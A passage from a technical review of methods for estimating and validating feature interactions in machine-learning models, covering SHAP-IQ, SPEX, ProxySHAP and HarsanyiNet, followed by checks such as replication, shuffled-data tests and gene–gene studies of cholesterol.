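An older method estimates the Shapley interaction index by drawing random orders of the variables and computing second differences along each order. An order updates the estimate for a pair only if the two variables are adjacent in it. With 20 variables, one order takes about 40 calls to the network and updates 19 of the 190 pairs.

Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, rearranged the formula so that each call updates all the scores. They write an index as a weighted sum over all masked inputs,

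$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S|-|S\cap T|}\;m\bigl(|T|-|S\cap T|\bigr)\,\bigl[v(T)-v(\varnothing)\bigr],$$

where m(t) is the weight that the index gives to a context of t variables. The output v(T) no longer depends on S, and only its weight does. In the three-variable game, every weight for a pair is +1/2 or −1/2. The output v(12) = 6 adds 3 to the score of {1,2} and subtracts 3 from the score of {1,3}.

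The estimator works in three steps:

1. Run all the smallest and largest sets exactly, as far as the budget allows.
2. Draw the remaining masked inputs at random.
3. Multiply each drawn output by its weight, divide by the probability of drawing it, and average.

SHAP-IQ makes no assumptions about the network. Its estimates are correct on average and converge to the exact values, and the spread of the samples gives a standard error for each score. It can estimate every index that satisfies the linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms, but for Faith-Shap it can estimate scores only for the largest sets reported.

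Fumagalli and colleagues tested SHAP-IQ on film reviews of 14 words and on photographs divided into 14 regions, where they could compute the exact answer. SHAP-IQ was more accurate than sampling random orders for the Shapley interaction index and for Shapley–Taylor, but a regression method did better for Faith-Shap on the language model. SHAP-IQ beat the regression on a synthetic function of 30 variables with 50 random interactions of all sizes, probably because a regression restricted to pairs fits interactions among many variables badly.

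The main weakness is that the random error grows quickly with interaction size. Suppose that we sample 20 variables by first drawing a set size at random and then a set of that size. The input in which only a particular pair is unmasked comes up once in 3,990 draws, so the estimator has to multiply its output by 210 to compensate. For a particular triple, it comes up once in 23,940 draws and the factor is 1,330. A few rare draws then dominate the estimate. (Running the smallest sets exactly removes the worst of these factors, which may be why Fumagalli and colleagues found that the exact part alone, with no sampling at all, worked surprisingly well.)

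Thies and colleagues prove the general rule for the Shapley interaction index. With n variables and m calls to the network, the variance of a single variable's score is at most proportional to log(n)/m. For a set of s ≥ 2 variables, it is proportional to nˢ⁻¹/m. With 100 variables, going from pairs to triples can therefore take about 100 times as many calls for the same accuracy. The variance is also proportional to the square of the largest output, so subtracting a good approximation of the network before sampling should reduce it. ProxySHAP, described below, uses this idea.

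### Fitting the scores by regression

KernelSHAP, a standard method for Shapley values, treats them as the coefficients of a weighted regression that predicts the model's output on each masked input. Faith-Shap extends this regression directly to interactions. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) gives the first known regression of this kind for the Shapley interaction index.

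Their method fits one interaction size at a time. It estimates the Shapley values first, subtracts their predictions from the outputs, and fits the pairs to what is left. If the analyst wants triples, it subtracts again and continues. The prediction after the pair step is

$$\hat v_2(T)=\sum_{i\in T}\phi_i-\tfrac12\sum_{\{i,j\}\text{ split by }T} I(\{i,j\}),$$

where T splits a pair if exactly one of its members is unmasked. In the three-variable game, the Shapley values alone predict an output of 3.17 when only variable 1 is unmasked. The pair step subtracts half of 4 and half of 1, which gives 0.67. The true output is 1, and the remaining error comes from the three-way effect.

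On a bike-rental model with 12 variables and a house-price model with 8, KernelSHAP-IQ was clearly more accurate than SHAP-IQ, random orders and SVARM-IQ (a refinement of SHAP-IQ that averages separately over groups of similar masked inputs). On 14-word reviews, it was as accurate as SVARM-IQ for pairs and more accurate for triples. For one house in San Francisco, latitude had a clearly positive Shapley value, but its own effect almost vanished once the fit included pairs, because the model's prediction depended on latitude and longitude together.

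Fumagalli and colleagues proved that the regression gives the right answer for single variables and pairs. They conjecture that it also does so for larger sets, and their numerical checks support this. Errors also accumulate, because the pairs are fitted to what the Shapley values leave unexplained, and a poor estimate of those values makes that remainder wrong. A simpler variant fits all sizes in one regression. It doesn't converge to the correct interactions, but it was often more accurate on a small budget.

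Regression needs at least as many calls to the network as it has coefficients, and preferably many more. With 100 variables, there are 5,050 coefficients if the regression includes interactions up to pairs, and 166,750 if it also includes triples. That rules out triples for most networks with this many variables, unless the analyst can assume most coefficients are zero.

### SPEX: decoding a sparse set of interactions

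In SPEX, Kang and colleagues assume that only a few interactions are large and that each involves few variables, usually no more than five. (A later section covers attempts to prove that trained networks have this sparsity.) They then design the masks so that they can find the large interactions without checking every candidate.

SPEX searches for Fourier coefficients instead of Harsanyi interactions. The Fourier coefficient of a set T is

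$$F(T)=\frac1{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(S).$$

The Fourier coefficient F(T) compares the outputs for which an even number of T's variables are unmasked with those for which the number is odd. In the three-variable game, F({1,2}) = (14 − 6)/8 = 1, and multiplying this by four gives the pair's Banzhaf interaction, 4. The other indices can be computed from the coefficients with similar formulas. Using Fourier coefficients reduces the effect of noise because each one is an average. A Harsanyi interaction of five variables adds and subtracts 32 outputs at full weight, so small errors in them add up. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm based on Harsanyi interactions failed in practice for this reason.

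The method has three steps.

Each variable gets a random eight-bit code. The XOR of the codes in a set of variables determines which of 256 bins holds that set's Fourier coefficient. A short calculation on the model's outputs for 256 suitably chosen masked inputs gives the sum of the coefficients in each bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient.

To identify the set in each bin, SPEX repeats the 256 calls after switching a fixed group of variables, so that masked variables become unmasked and vice versa. A set's coefficient changes sign if the set shares an odd number of variables with the group. The pattern of sign changes over several groups identifies the set. SPEX takes the groups from a BCH code, an error-correcting code used in telecommunications, which tolerates some wrong signs and needs only about 33 groups for 100 variables.

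To separate coefficients that share a bin, SPEX sorts them into bins in three independent ways. Two coefficients that share a bin in one sorting usually fall into different bins in another. When SPEX identifies a coefficient, it can subtract it from its bins in the other sortings, which exposes more coefficients.

The number of calls is about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n, or roughly 25,000 for 100 variables and 38,000 for 1,000. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 20,000 for 100 variables. Because the masks are fixed in advance, all the calls can run in parallel, but early results can't guide the choice of later masks.

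To test the result, Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness: how well the scores predict the network's output on masked inputs that played no part in computing them. The usual measure is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S(\hat v(S)-v(S))^2}{\sum_S(v(S)-\bar v)^2},$$

where v̂(S) is the prediction and v̄ is the mean output. An R² of 1 is perfect, and always predicting the mean gives 0. On film reviews and two question-answering tasks, SPEX was up to about 20% more faithful than methods that score single variables. On inputs short enough for methods that list every interaction, it was about as faithful as the best of them. In a question with 128 sentences of background text, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. Kang and colleagues also used it to examine why a language model failed an altered trolley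 problem.

The test masks hide each variable with probability 1/2, so almost all masks of a 256-word review hide between 110 and 146 words. A high R² therefore shows that the scores predict the network's output when about half the words are hidden, but it is little evidence that they predict the effect of small edits to the original review.

SPEX can fail altogether if the network has no sparse structure. Even when it works, 20,000 calls to a large language model is a lot.

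### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy assumption

ProxySPEX reduces the number of calls by also assuming that large interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a set has a large Fourier coefficient, so do its subsets. Butler and colleagues measure this with the direct subset rate. For each of the k largest coefficients, they remove one variable at a time from its set and record how often the smaller set is also among the k largest, then average these rates. If the four largest coefficients belong to ∅, {1}, {2} and {1,3}, the only missing subset is {3}, so {1,3} has a rate of 1/2, the other three sets have a rate of 1, and the average is 7/8.

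They ran SPEX on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images until R² exceeded 0.9. The direct subset rate was above 80% at every k they tried. A looser measure, which requires only that some chain of growing subsets leads up to each set with a large interaction, was close to 100%. A stricter measure, which requires every subset to have a large interaction, fell somewhat as k grew.

This evidence supports using the assumption to find Fourier coefficients, but it doesn't show that a network's Harsanyi interactions are hierarchical. In the earlier example, four variables add 1 to the output when all four are present and otherwise do nothing. This function has only one Harsanyi interaction, but all 16 subsets have Fourier coefficients of the same size, 1/16, so the direct subset rate is 100%. The Fourier coefficients of any pure AND look hierarchical in this way. Those of XOR do not, because apart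 from a constant, the only nonzero coefficient is the one for the full set of variables.

The algorithm relies on gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree predicts the output through a series of questions such as "is word 12 masked?", and boosting adds many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before it. Trees choose their questions one at a time, so they find a combination easily if its members already have some effect on the average output. ProxySPEX proceeds as follows:

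1. Mask each variable with probability 1/2 and record the network's output. Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masked inputs, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 variables.
2. Fit boosted trees to these outputs, and choose their settings by cross-validation.
3. Read the Fourier coefficients off the trees and keep the largest. About 200 were enough to match the faithfulness of the full list.
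4. If it improves the fit, re-estimate the coefficients that remain with a regression on the same outputs.

On film reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the calls. Total time fell less than the number of calls, by about threefold for a small sentiment model and fivefold for a larger image–text model, because fitting the trees also takes time. Over four datasets with inputs of 60 to 512 variables, ProxySPEX was roughly 15–25% more faithful than the LASSO, a regression on single variables that sets weak coefficients to zero.

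Butler and colleagues also built a synthetic function from ten random interactions of five variables each, with no effects from smaller subsets of those variables. Boosted trees did poorly on it, as the hierarchy assumption would suggest. Very large ANDs are also a problem, even though they satisfy the assumption. A given set of ten variables is fully unmasked in only one of every 1,024 random inputs, so a budget of 5,000 calls includes about five such inputs.

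### ProxySHAP

ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the trees, which differ from those of the network wherever the trees fit badly. ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues published in May 2026, can correct for this difference. It uses the linearity of the indices: if v̂ is the trees' prediction, then

$$I_S(v)=I_S(\hat v)+I_S(v-\hat v).$$

ProxySHAP computes the trees' interactions exactly and estimates those of the remaining error by sampling.

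It chooses the number of unmasked variables uniformly at random, then chooses a random set of that size, so many inputs are nearly intact. Any ten given variables are all unmasked in about one input out of 11, compared with one in 1,024 under ProxySPEX's masks. It then fits boosted trees to the outputs, using the standard package XGBoost by default.

#### Exact interactions from trees

Each path through a tree ends in a leaf with a fixed prediction. An input reaches leaf j if all variables in the set Rⱼ are unmasked and all variables in the set Lⱼ are masked. Suppose a leaf adds 5 to the output when variable 1 is unmasked and variable 2 is masked. Its Harsanyi interactions are +5 for {1} and −5 for {1,2}, because unmasking variable 2 removes the effect.

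A leaf that requires many masked variables has a long list of such terms. But the share of a Harsanyi interaction that an index passes on to S depends only on the sizes of the sets, so terms of equal size can be added together. With cⱼ as the leaf's prediction, the result is

$$I_S(\hat v)=\sum_{j:\,S\subseteq L_j\cup R_j}c_j\sum_{i=0}^{|L_j\setminus S|}(-1)^{|S\cap L_j|+i}\binom{|L_j\setminus S|}{i}\,q\bigl(|R_j|+|S\cap L_j|+i\bigr),$$

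where q(t) is the share from a set of size t, as in the section on indices.

Computing one score takes a single pass through the trees. The Fourier method in ProxySPEX can produce up to 4ᵈ coefficients for a tree of depth d, or 65,536 at depth 8, so it has to discard many of them. In tests on nine datasets, the new extraction method was 2 to more than 10,000 times faster, except for triples in very shallow trees on some large datasets. The formula also gives zero for any set whose variables never appear together on a path, which keeps the list of non-zero scores short.

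#### When to correct the remaining error

ProxySHAP computes the correction by subtracting the trees' predictions from the network's recorded outputs and applying the SHAP-IQ formula to the differences. This requires no new network calls. If the trees fit well, the differences are small, which keeps the sampling error small. If the sample includes all 2ⁿ masked inputs, the corrected result is exact.

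The sampling error still grows with interaction size and can exceed the error that the correction is meant to remove. Thies and colleagues compared results with and without the correction on 32 tabular datasets. For pairs, it reduced the error in models with up to 90 variables if the budget was large enough. For triples, it made the results worse above 30 variables even with large budgets. They recommend using the correction mainly below 30 variables, and otherwise only when the number of calls is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹, where k is the largest interaction size. In medium-sized problems, this meant more than 10,000 calls. For Banzhaf pairs, the correction stopped helping at about 35 variables with a budget of 35,000 calls.

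#### The comparison on 54 datasets

Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP against KernelSHAP-IQ, ProxySPEX, SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ and random orders on 54 datasets of tables, images, text, molecules and image–text pairs. They generally explained 30 predictions per dataset and measured the squared error relative to the exact scores. ProxySHAP had the lowest error in most settings, often by several orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ sometimes did best for pairs with about 30 variables and many model calls. A version of ProxySHAP that replaces the trees with a linear model of single variables and small sets also did best on a few datasets, but it becomes too slow with many variables.

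The result is less general than the number of datasets suggests. For every table with more than 25 variables, including all three datasets with more than 1,000, the model being explained was itself a set of boosted trees, which gives a tree-based estimator an obvious advantage. Thies and colleagues used trees because they needed exact scores for comparison and could compute them for trees. They acknowledge the concern and point to networks and synthetic functions on which ProxySHAP kept its lead. But the cases with exact scores had at most 25 variables for images, text and tables, 35 for molecules, and 90 for the synthetic functions.

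The image–text network CLIP is a harder test, with about 60–72 variables per input and no exact scores. The researchers added or removed variables in order of estimated importance and recorded how fast the output changed. ProxySHAP without correction did better than ProxySPEX and the regression originally designed for the task. The correction didn't help and made the computation about ten times slower.

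ProxySHAP's accuracy also depends on how well the trees fit. Thies and colleagues found that 2,000 trees of depth 3 worked much better than the default of 100 trees of depth 6 on tables with more than 1,000 variables and on small budgets. They ran ProxySPEX with the same default trees as ProxySHAP, which isolates the effect of how interactions are extracted from the trees but leaves out the tuning Butler and colleagues had used. The more suitable settings didn't improve ProxySPEX on the largest tables, so tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two methods.

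### HarsanyiNet: building the interactions into the network

Another way to avoid the lengthy computation is to train a network whose interactions can be read directly from its hidden units. In HarsanyiNet, which Lu Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, each hidden unit follows an AND rule and outputs zero unless all the inputs connected to it are active. Masking a variable makes that variable inactive, so each unit contributes only when a particular set of variables is present. The network's output is a weighted sum of these units.

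A HarsanyiNet for the three-variable game could have four units, which contribute 1 for {1}, 2 for {2}, 3 for {1,2} and 2 for {1,2,3}. Masking variable 3 switches off only the last unit, so the output falls from 8 to 6. The Harsanyi interaction of a set is the sum of the contributions of all units that depend on exactly that set. One run of the network gives every interaction, from which we can compute the exact Shapley values.

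A HarsanyiNet can't explain a network that already exists, because training one on the same data produces a different network, which may rely on different combinations of input variables. Its design also determines how masking works, and it can't have more interactions than it has units. It is a reasonable option for a new model if exact interactions matter more than the freedom to choose an architecture.

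### Choosing an estimator

The table gives a starting point for networks that the analyst can query but not redesign.

| Variables | Interaction size | Method | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 | any | Exact, from all masked inputs | up to 32,768 |
| 16–25 | any | Exact if calls are cheap | 65,536 to 33 million |
| 16–29 | pairs | ProxySHAP with correction, or KernelSHAP-IQ | thousands |
| 30–100 | pairs | ProxySHAP, with correction only on a large budget | thousands; over 10,000 to correct |
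| 16–100 | triples and larger | ProxySHAP, usually without correction | thousands |
| Over 100 | any | ProxySHAP without correction, or ProxySPEX | several times n log₂ n |

SHAP-IQ is still useful for getting standard errors for a few chosen scores, since it can estimate those scores without estimating the rest. SPEX is worth its extra calls if there is reason to expect variables to have an effect together but not individually or in smaller groups, as in XOR. The shapiq package includes SHAP-IQ, KernelSHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ and ProxySPEX, so trying several estimators on the same problem takes little programming.

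The best way to save time depends on how long each model call takes. Thies and colleagues compared running times with calls that took 0, 1, 10 and 100 milliseconds. When calls are nearly instantaneous, the estimator's own computation takes up most of the running time, and uncorrected ProxySHAP is much faster than ProxySPEX. At 100 milliseconds, the difference is small, and tuning the trees is a better use of time than making more calls. In one of Butler and colleagues' experiments, which switched off parts of a language model instead of masking its input, each call took 1.7 seconds and 5,000 calls took about two and a half hours. At that speed, running all million masked versions of a 20-variable input would have taken three weeks.

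Any method's faithfulness should be measured on a few hundred held-out masked inputs. Some of these should have only a few variables masked, because R² on half-masked inputs can be high even when the scores poorly predict the effect of small changes to the original input. If R² is low, the trees or the regression have missed much of what the network does, so their list of interactions describes it poorly.

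## Checking that a measured interaction is real

Suppose a hospital study reports that drug dose and kidney function interact in a network that predicts deaths. The claim may be that the estimate of the interaction is correct, that the network relies on this combination, or that the effect of dose in actual patients depends on their kidney function. Each claim needs its own tests, because an accurate estimate can describe a network that has learned noise.

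| Claim | Tests | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is correct | Functions with known interactions, additive models, repeated runs | Known interactions are missing, additive models get nonzero scores, or signs change between runs |
| The network uses the interaction | Unseen masks, removal of variables, natural changes to the input | The scores predict the output badly, or changing the named variables has little effect |
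| The interaction exists in the world | Retraining, new data, shuffled data, experiments | The interaction disappears, or shuffled data give equally high scores |

### Known answers, additive models and repeated runs

The simplest check is to run the estimator on a function whose interactions you can work out by hand. The right answer depends on the index. In the three-variable game, the pair {1,3} should have a Harsanyi interaction of 0 but a Shapley interaction index of 1.

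Many papers generate data from the function, train a model on the data and look for the interactions in the model, instead of giving the estimator the function itself. Chen, Jiang and colleagues did this in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (2024), using the ten synthetic functions of Tsang and colleagues. They used 30 variables, only 10 of which affected the outcome, and repeated the process 20 times, from data generation to training. This tests the whole procedure, but if a known pair is missing, the model may have failed to learn it. Convolutional networks, which suit images better than tables, yielded fewer of the true pairs than other models did.

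Another check is to apply the interaction measure to a model that is additive by construction, such as a linear regression without product terms. Every pair of inputs should score zero on the scale where the model is additive, unless masked inputs are replaced with values sampled conditional on the unmasked ones, which mixes correlations from the data into the score.

Some published measures fail this check. *Prediction of Adherence to an Online Wellness Program* (Aly, Young and colleagues, 2026) analysed the attendance of 1,218 people with limited mobility. For each pair of variables, the study fitted one model to each variable alone and a third to both. Its synergy score is the average error of the two single-variable models minus the error of the joint model.

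Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂, where each variable is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Knowing one variable leaves an average absolute error of 1 and knowing both leaves none, so the synergy score is 1 even though the function only adds the variables. If the outcome is x₁ alone, the error is 0 when only x₁ is known, 1 when only x₂ is known, and 0 when both are known. The score is then 0.5, although x₂ has no effect on the outcome.

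The study's highest scores, about 0.9 percentage points of attendance, were for low education combined with either life satisfaction or emotional support. Aly and colleagues interpret these as interactions with practical implications for coaching. But the scores may be high only because two useful variables predict better than one. The study's best model, a Bayesian ridge regression, was additive.

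To check for random error, the analyst keeps the network and the input fixed, draws new masks and recomputes the scores. If a pair changes sign or drops out of the top ten, the analyst used too few masks. Stable scores can still be wrong, because repetition doesn't reveal systematic error. For example, ArchDetect always misses the interactions in the four-input ReLU unit described earlier.

### Unseen masks and removal tests

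Faithfulness on unseen masks is the usual evidence that a list of interactions describes the network. Kang and colleagues measured it on 10,000 random masks for each input. The R² applies to the whole list and can be high even if an important interaction is missing. If we leave the three-way effect out of the Harsanyi interactions for the three-variable game, R² over the eight masked inputs is still 0.93, although the prediction for the original input is 6 instead of 8. If we leave out only the effect of {1,2}, R² falls to 0.70. Deleting one interaction at a time shows how much each one contributes to the fit.

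In a removal test, the analyst uses the scores to choose the r variables whose removal should change the output most, masks them, and measures the change as a fraction of the original output. Kang and colleagues found that SPEX did about as well as pairwise indices on short film reviews, and better than them on two question-answering tasks with 32–63 variables. On longer inputs, it did better than single-variable methods. This last comparison matters most because masking individually important variables also changes the output a lot. A large change is evidence for interactions only if it is larger than the change from masking the variables chosen by the best single-variable scores.

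Another check compares the ten strongest interactions for each question with the sentences that human annotators marked as necessary for the answer. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf. However, this check measures agreement with people, and the network may not rely on the same sentences. If a language model answers from memory, or from a sentence the annotators did not mark, a correct explanation will score badly.

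Tests on unseen masks and removal tests both use masked inputs, so masking artefacts can affect both the interaction scores and the test results. A more independent check is to change the variables in the measured interaction while keeping the input natural, for example by replacing words with synonyms.

### The trolley problem

Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, an altered version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading *away* from five people tied to the track. You are near a lever that can change its direction, but you haven't stretched, so pulling it might strain you. The model has to answer "True" or "False" to the statement that you should not pull the lever. The right answer is "True", since nobody is in danger, but GPT-4o mini answered "False" 92.1% of the time.

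To explain the failure, they used the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False" as the output, and replaced masked words with an unknown-word token. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was overfitted to the original puzzle, which is associated with these words.

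The two explanations imply different repairs, and both can be tested without masking. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, report that replacing "trolley" with synonyms such as "tram" or "streetcar", as the single-variable scores suggested, had little effect on the answers. When they replaced all four words with synonyms, the failure rate dropped to nearly zero. The reworded prompts contain no mask tokens, so masking artefacts can't explain the improvement.

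The experiment is less informative about the form of the interaction. If the failure required all four original words, as an AND does, replacing "trolley" alone should have prevented it, because that changes two of the four. "Tram" may be close enough in meaning to preserve most of the effect, whereas a mask removes it. "Pulling" and "lever" may also have caused most of the effect, which could be tested by replacing only those two words. Another control would replace four unrelated words, since any larger edit makes the prompt less like the familiar puzzle.

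This case study, by the method's developers, also covers just one prompt and one model. It shows that a measured interaction can lead to a repair that single-variable scores miss, but not how often this happens. To find out, one could collect a hundred wrong answers, choose the replacements before testing them, and count how many errors each method's replacements correct.

### Equally accurate models with different interactions

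A network may use an interaction that its training data did not require. For example, two yes/no variables might agree for every patient in the data, such as having diabetes and taking a diabetes drug. If the outcome is 1 for patients with both and 0 for patients with neither, three simple models fit the data perfectly.

| Model | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
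| The first variable alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The three models make identical predictions for every patient in the data, but the first has no interaction, the second has synergy and the third has redundancy. Their predictions could differ only for patients with just one of the two variables. Held-out data from the same hospital won't help if such patients are missing there too. Correlations in real data are rarely perfect, but if only a few patients have one variable without the other, the choice of model or its random starting weights may determine which interaction it learns.

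Many different models can predict almost equally well, which is known as the Rashomon effect. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), ten models of one dataset had nearly identical accuracy, but a variable that ranked first in one model ranked eleventh of 20 in another. Scores for pairs of variables may well vary more than these single-variable scores, because they depend on combinations of values that are rarer in the data. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) also warns that equally good models may learn different patterns.

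Chen and colleagues found that models disagreed about which pairs of variables interact in a dataset of 442 people with diabetes and ten measurements each. Three types of model identified an interaction between body-mass index and blood triglycerides as important for the progress of the disease. A transformer instead identified interactions between blood pressure and high-density lipoprotein, and between age and sex. The researchers found published support for each interaction, which suggests that finding a plausible explanation in the literature is a weak test of whether a measured interaction is real.

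It makes sense to retrain the network from new starting weights and on resampled data, and to fit at least one other type of model. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes methods that report the range of a variable's scores over all models that perform about equally well, and the same can be done for pairs of variables. If the scores for dose and kidney function range from negative to positive, the data don't settle how the two combine. A narrow range is encouraging but not conclusive, because networks of the same design can share a bias.

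### Genes and cholesterol

An interaction score can be stable across retraining and still be no larger than chance would produce. Cui, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2022) developed a significance test for this in *Gene–gene interaction detection with deep learning*, then looked for the same interactions in a second population.

They used data on 424,389 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict HDL, LDL and total cholesterol. They started with 17,168 SNPs (common differences at single positions in the DNA) in and around 65 genes already linked to cholesterol, then thinned the SNPs to about 4,000 inputs per outcome. Before training, they removed the effects of age, sex and broad ancestry from the outcomes.

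A small subnetwork combines each gene's SNPs into one number, so each gene becomes a single variable, and SNPs from different genes can interact only after that layer. Cui and colleagues computed the Shapley interaction score for each pair of these gene numbers, with the mean as the baseline. They computed the scores on people not seen in training, took absolute values, and averaged over those people and 50 networks with different starting weights.

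Absolute values can't cancel, so even pure noise gives every pair a positive score. There are also 2,080 pairs of genes, and testing each at the 5% level would produce about 104 false findings per outcome if no genes interacted. The scores therefore need a comparison with data that contain no interactions. Cui and colleagues created such data as follows:

1. Train a network that can only add the effects of the genes.
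2. Subtract its predictions from the real outcomes, which leaves a residual for each person.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the people and add them back to the predictions.
4. Train the full network on these new outcomes and compute its interaction scores.
5. Repeat with new shuffles.

The shuffled data keep each gene's separate effect but destroy the interactions. If shuffled datasets have on average two pairs above some cut-off and the real data have 20, about two of the 20 are probably false, a false discovery rate of about 10%.

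Shuffling the cholesterol values would be easier, but it would also remove the separate effects, which make up most of the signal. The network would then learn very different gene numbers, and its interaction scores would be too low for a fair comparison. In simulations with ten genes, two older shuffling methods had this problem and labelled most non-interacting pairs as significant. The new method correctly rejected those pairs. When the simulated data had no interactions, its false positive rate matched the chosen significance level.

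At a false discovery rate of 10%, the real data gave 19 candidate interactions, of which about 17 should be genuine. Cui and colleagues then checked the candidates in FINRISK, a Finnish study with 4,620 usable participants. This was too few to train a new network, so they kept the gene numbers and the shape of each interaction learned from the British data. They tested whether each shape predicted the variation in the Finnish data that the two genes' separate effects left unexplained. Nine candidates passed at the 5% level, compared with about one expected by chance.

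| Outcome | Candidates | Replicated | Replicated gene pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDL cholesterol | 6 | 2 | *LIPC* with *CETP* and with *LIPG* |
| LDL cholesterol | 7 | 4 | *APOE* with *LDLR*, *SORT1*, *TRIB1* and *HMGCR* |
| Total cholesterol | 6 | 3 | *APOE* with *LDLR*, *PCSK9* and *LIPC* |

The nine findings are not fully independent, because *LDLR* and *APOE* appear twice and LDL makes up about 70% of total cholesterol. But a failure to replicate in such a small sample is weak evidence against a pair. The highest-scoring pair, *LPL* and *CETP*, narrowly failed to replicate (p = 0.07), although it belongs to a known cholesterol pathway.

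The standard method represents each gene in a pair by its most strongly associated SNP and tests the product of the two SNPs. In the British data, it would have missed five of the nine replicated interactions. One reason may be the shapes of interactions such as the effect of *LIPC* and *LIPG* on HDL, which is positive only when both gene numbers are high, much like an AND. The replicated interactions are small, and including them raised R² on held-out data by an average of 1.3% (range 0.2% to 3.9%).

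The standard method did slightly better than the network in simulations where the true interactions were products of single SNPs, and it generally had more power on the UK Biobank data. Cui and colleagues therefore recommend the network as a complement to the standard method. Their search could also miss genes that matter only in combination, because they selected all 65 genes for having strong effects on their own.

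Diamond, a method by Chen and colleagues, estimates the false discovery rate using "knockoffs" instead of shuffled data. Knockoffs are artificial copies of the variables that have the same correlations but carry no extra information about the outcome. The model is trained on the real variables and the copies together, and high scores for pairs that include a copy indicate how many of the real pairs are likely to be false. On the ten synthetic functions, Diamond kept the false discovery rate below its 20% target. Two methods based on permutation p-values did not, so using shuffled data does not guarantee a valid test. Diamond also failed when it used standard interaction scores directly, because these scores partly reflect each variable's separate effect, which Diamond had to remove first.

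### Why a predictive interaction may not be causal

Two variables interact causally if the effect of changing both differs from the sum of the effects of changing each alone. A network trained on observational data has no direct information about these effects. Sarpong and Commey note that most attribution methods measure associations, which can be interpreted as causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

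For example, suppose an unmeasured DNA variant raises cholesterol by 1 unit and nothing else affects cholesterol. A study measures two nearby markers, A and B. Because of shared ancestry, the people who carry the variant are exactly those who carry both markers. An accurate network will predict 1 for people with both markers and 0 for everyone else, so its second difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. But editing marker A out of a person's DNA would not change their cholesterol.

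Geneticists call this phantom epistasis (epistasis is their word for interaction between genes). De los Campos, Sorensen and Toro (2019), in *Imperfect Linkage Disequilibrium Generates Phantom Epistasis*, used one causal variant and two markers to show that imperfect correlation is enough to create an apparent interaction when the true effects are purely additive. *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies* gives the general condition for a regression: the unmeasured cause must be correlated with the product of the markers after accounting for each marker separately.

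A phantom interaction can pass every statistical test described so far. It will appear in retrained networks, be absent from shuffled data, and replicate in any population with the same pattern of ancestry. In the cholesterol study, the most suspect candidate is the interaction between *APOE* and *APOC1*, because these genes are neighbours on the same chromosome. It had the strongest support from the standard method in Britain (p = 0.001) but did not replicate in Finland (p = 0.51).

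Measured variables can cause a similar problem. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Diamond can't distinguish a direct interaction between two variables from one that arises because both interact with a third. In a study of deaths among 14,407 Americans, when the literature didn't directly support an interaction, they explained it through a third variable connected to both. This is risky because medical variables have so many known connections that one could probably find such a link for almost any pair.

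### Testing predicted interactions by experiment

The most direct way to establish a causal interaction is to change both variables and measure the result. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tests seven deep-learning models against such an experiment. The experimenters had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together in human leukaemia cells. For each of 1,000 other genes, the interaction is the second difference in activity, measured in real cells rather than computed from masked inputs.

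The data contained 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible ones, at a false discovery rate of 5%. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the models on all the single changes and half of the pairs, then asked them to predict the other half. None identified the interactions better than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells. (This baseline does predict interactions, since it disagrees with the sum of the separate effects wherever those are strong.)

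The same two haemoglobin genes kept appearing among the top predicted interactions. Most of the models predicted almost no change in these genes, although the single-gene experiments had shown strong effects. The predictions were far from the additive expectation because the models had failed to predict the separate effects, not because they had learned anything about combinations.

One of the seven models was GEARS. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* had reported that it predicts non-additive effects accurately. A newer model, described in *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations*, did better than a simple linear baseline on the same dataset, but that comparison measured overall accuracy, which depends mostly on the perturbations' separate effects. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq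 data*, a review of the field, describes the wider question of whether these models beat simple baselines as still open. The poor results show that a model's predicted interactions can be badly wrong even after training on dozens of real ones. They don't discredit interaction measures in general, because predicting what an untested pair will do is harder than detecting an interaction in data that include the pair.

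## Extracting a short list of AND and OR patterns

The checks in the previous section apply to one interaction at a time. A group led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University argues that, for a given input, a few dozen strong interactions together reproduce nearly everything a trained network does when parts of that input are masked. The group therefore treats these interactions as the network's basic inference patterns. The same group produced HarsanyiNet, the learned baseline values and the comparison of fourteen attribution methods.

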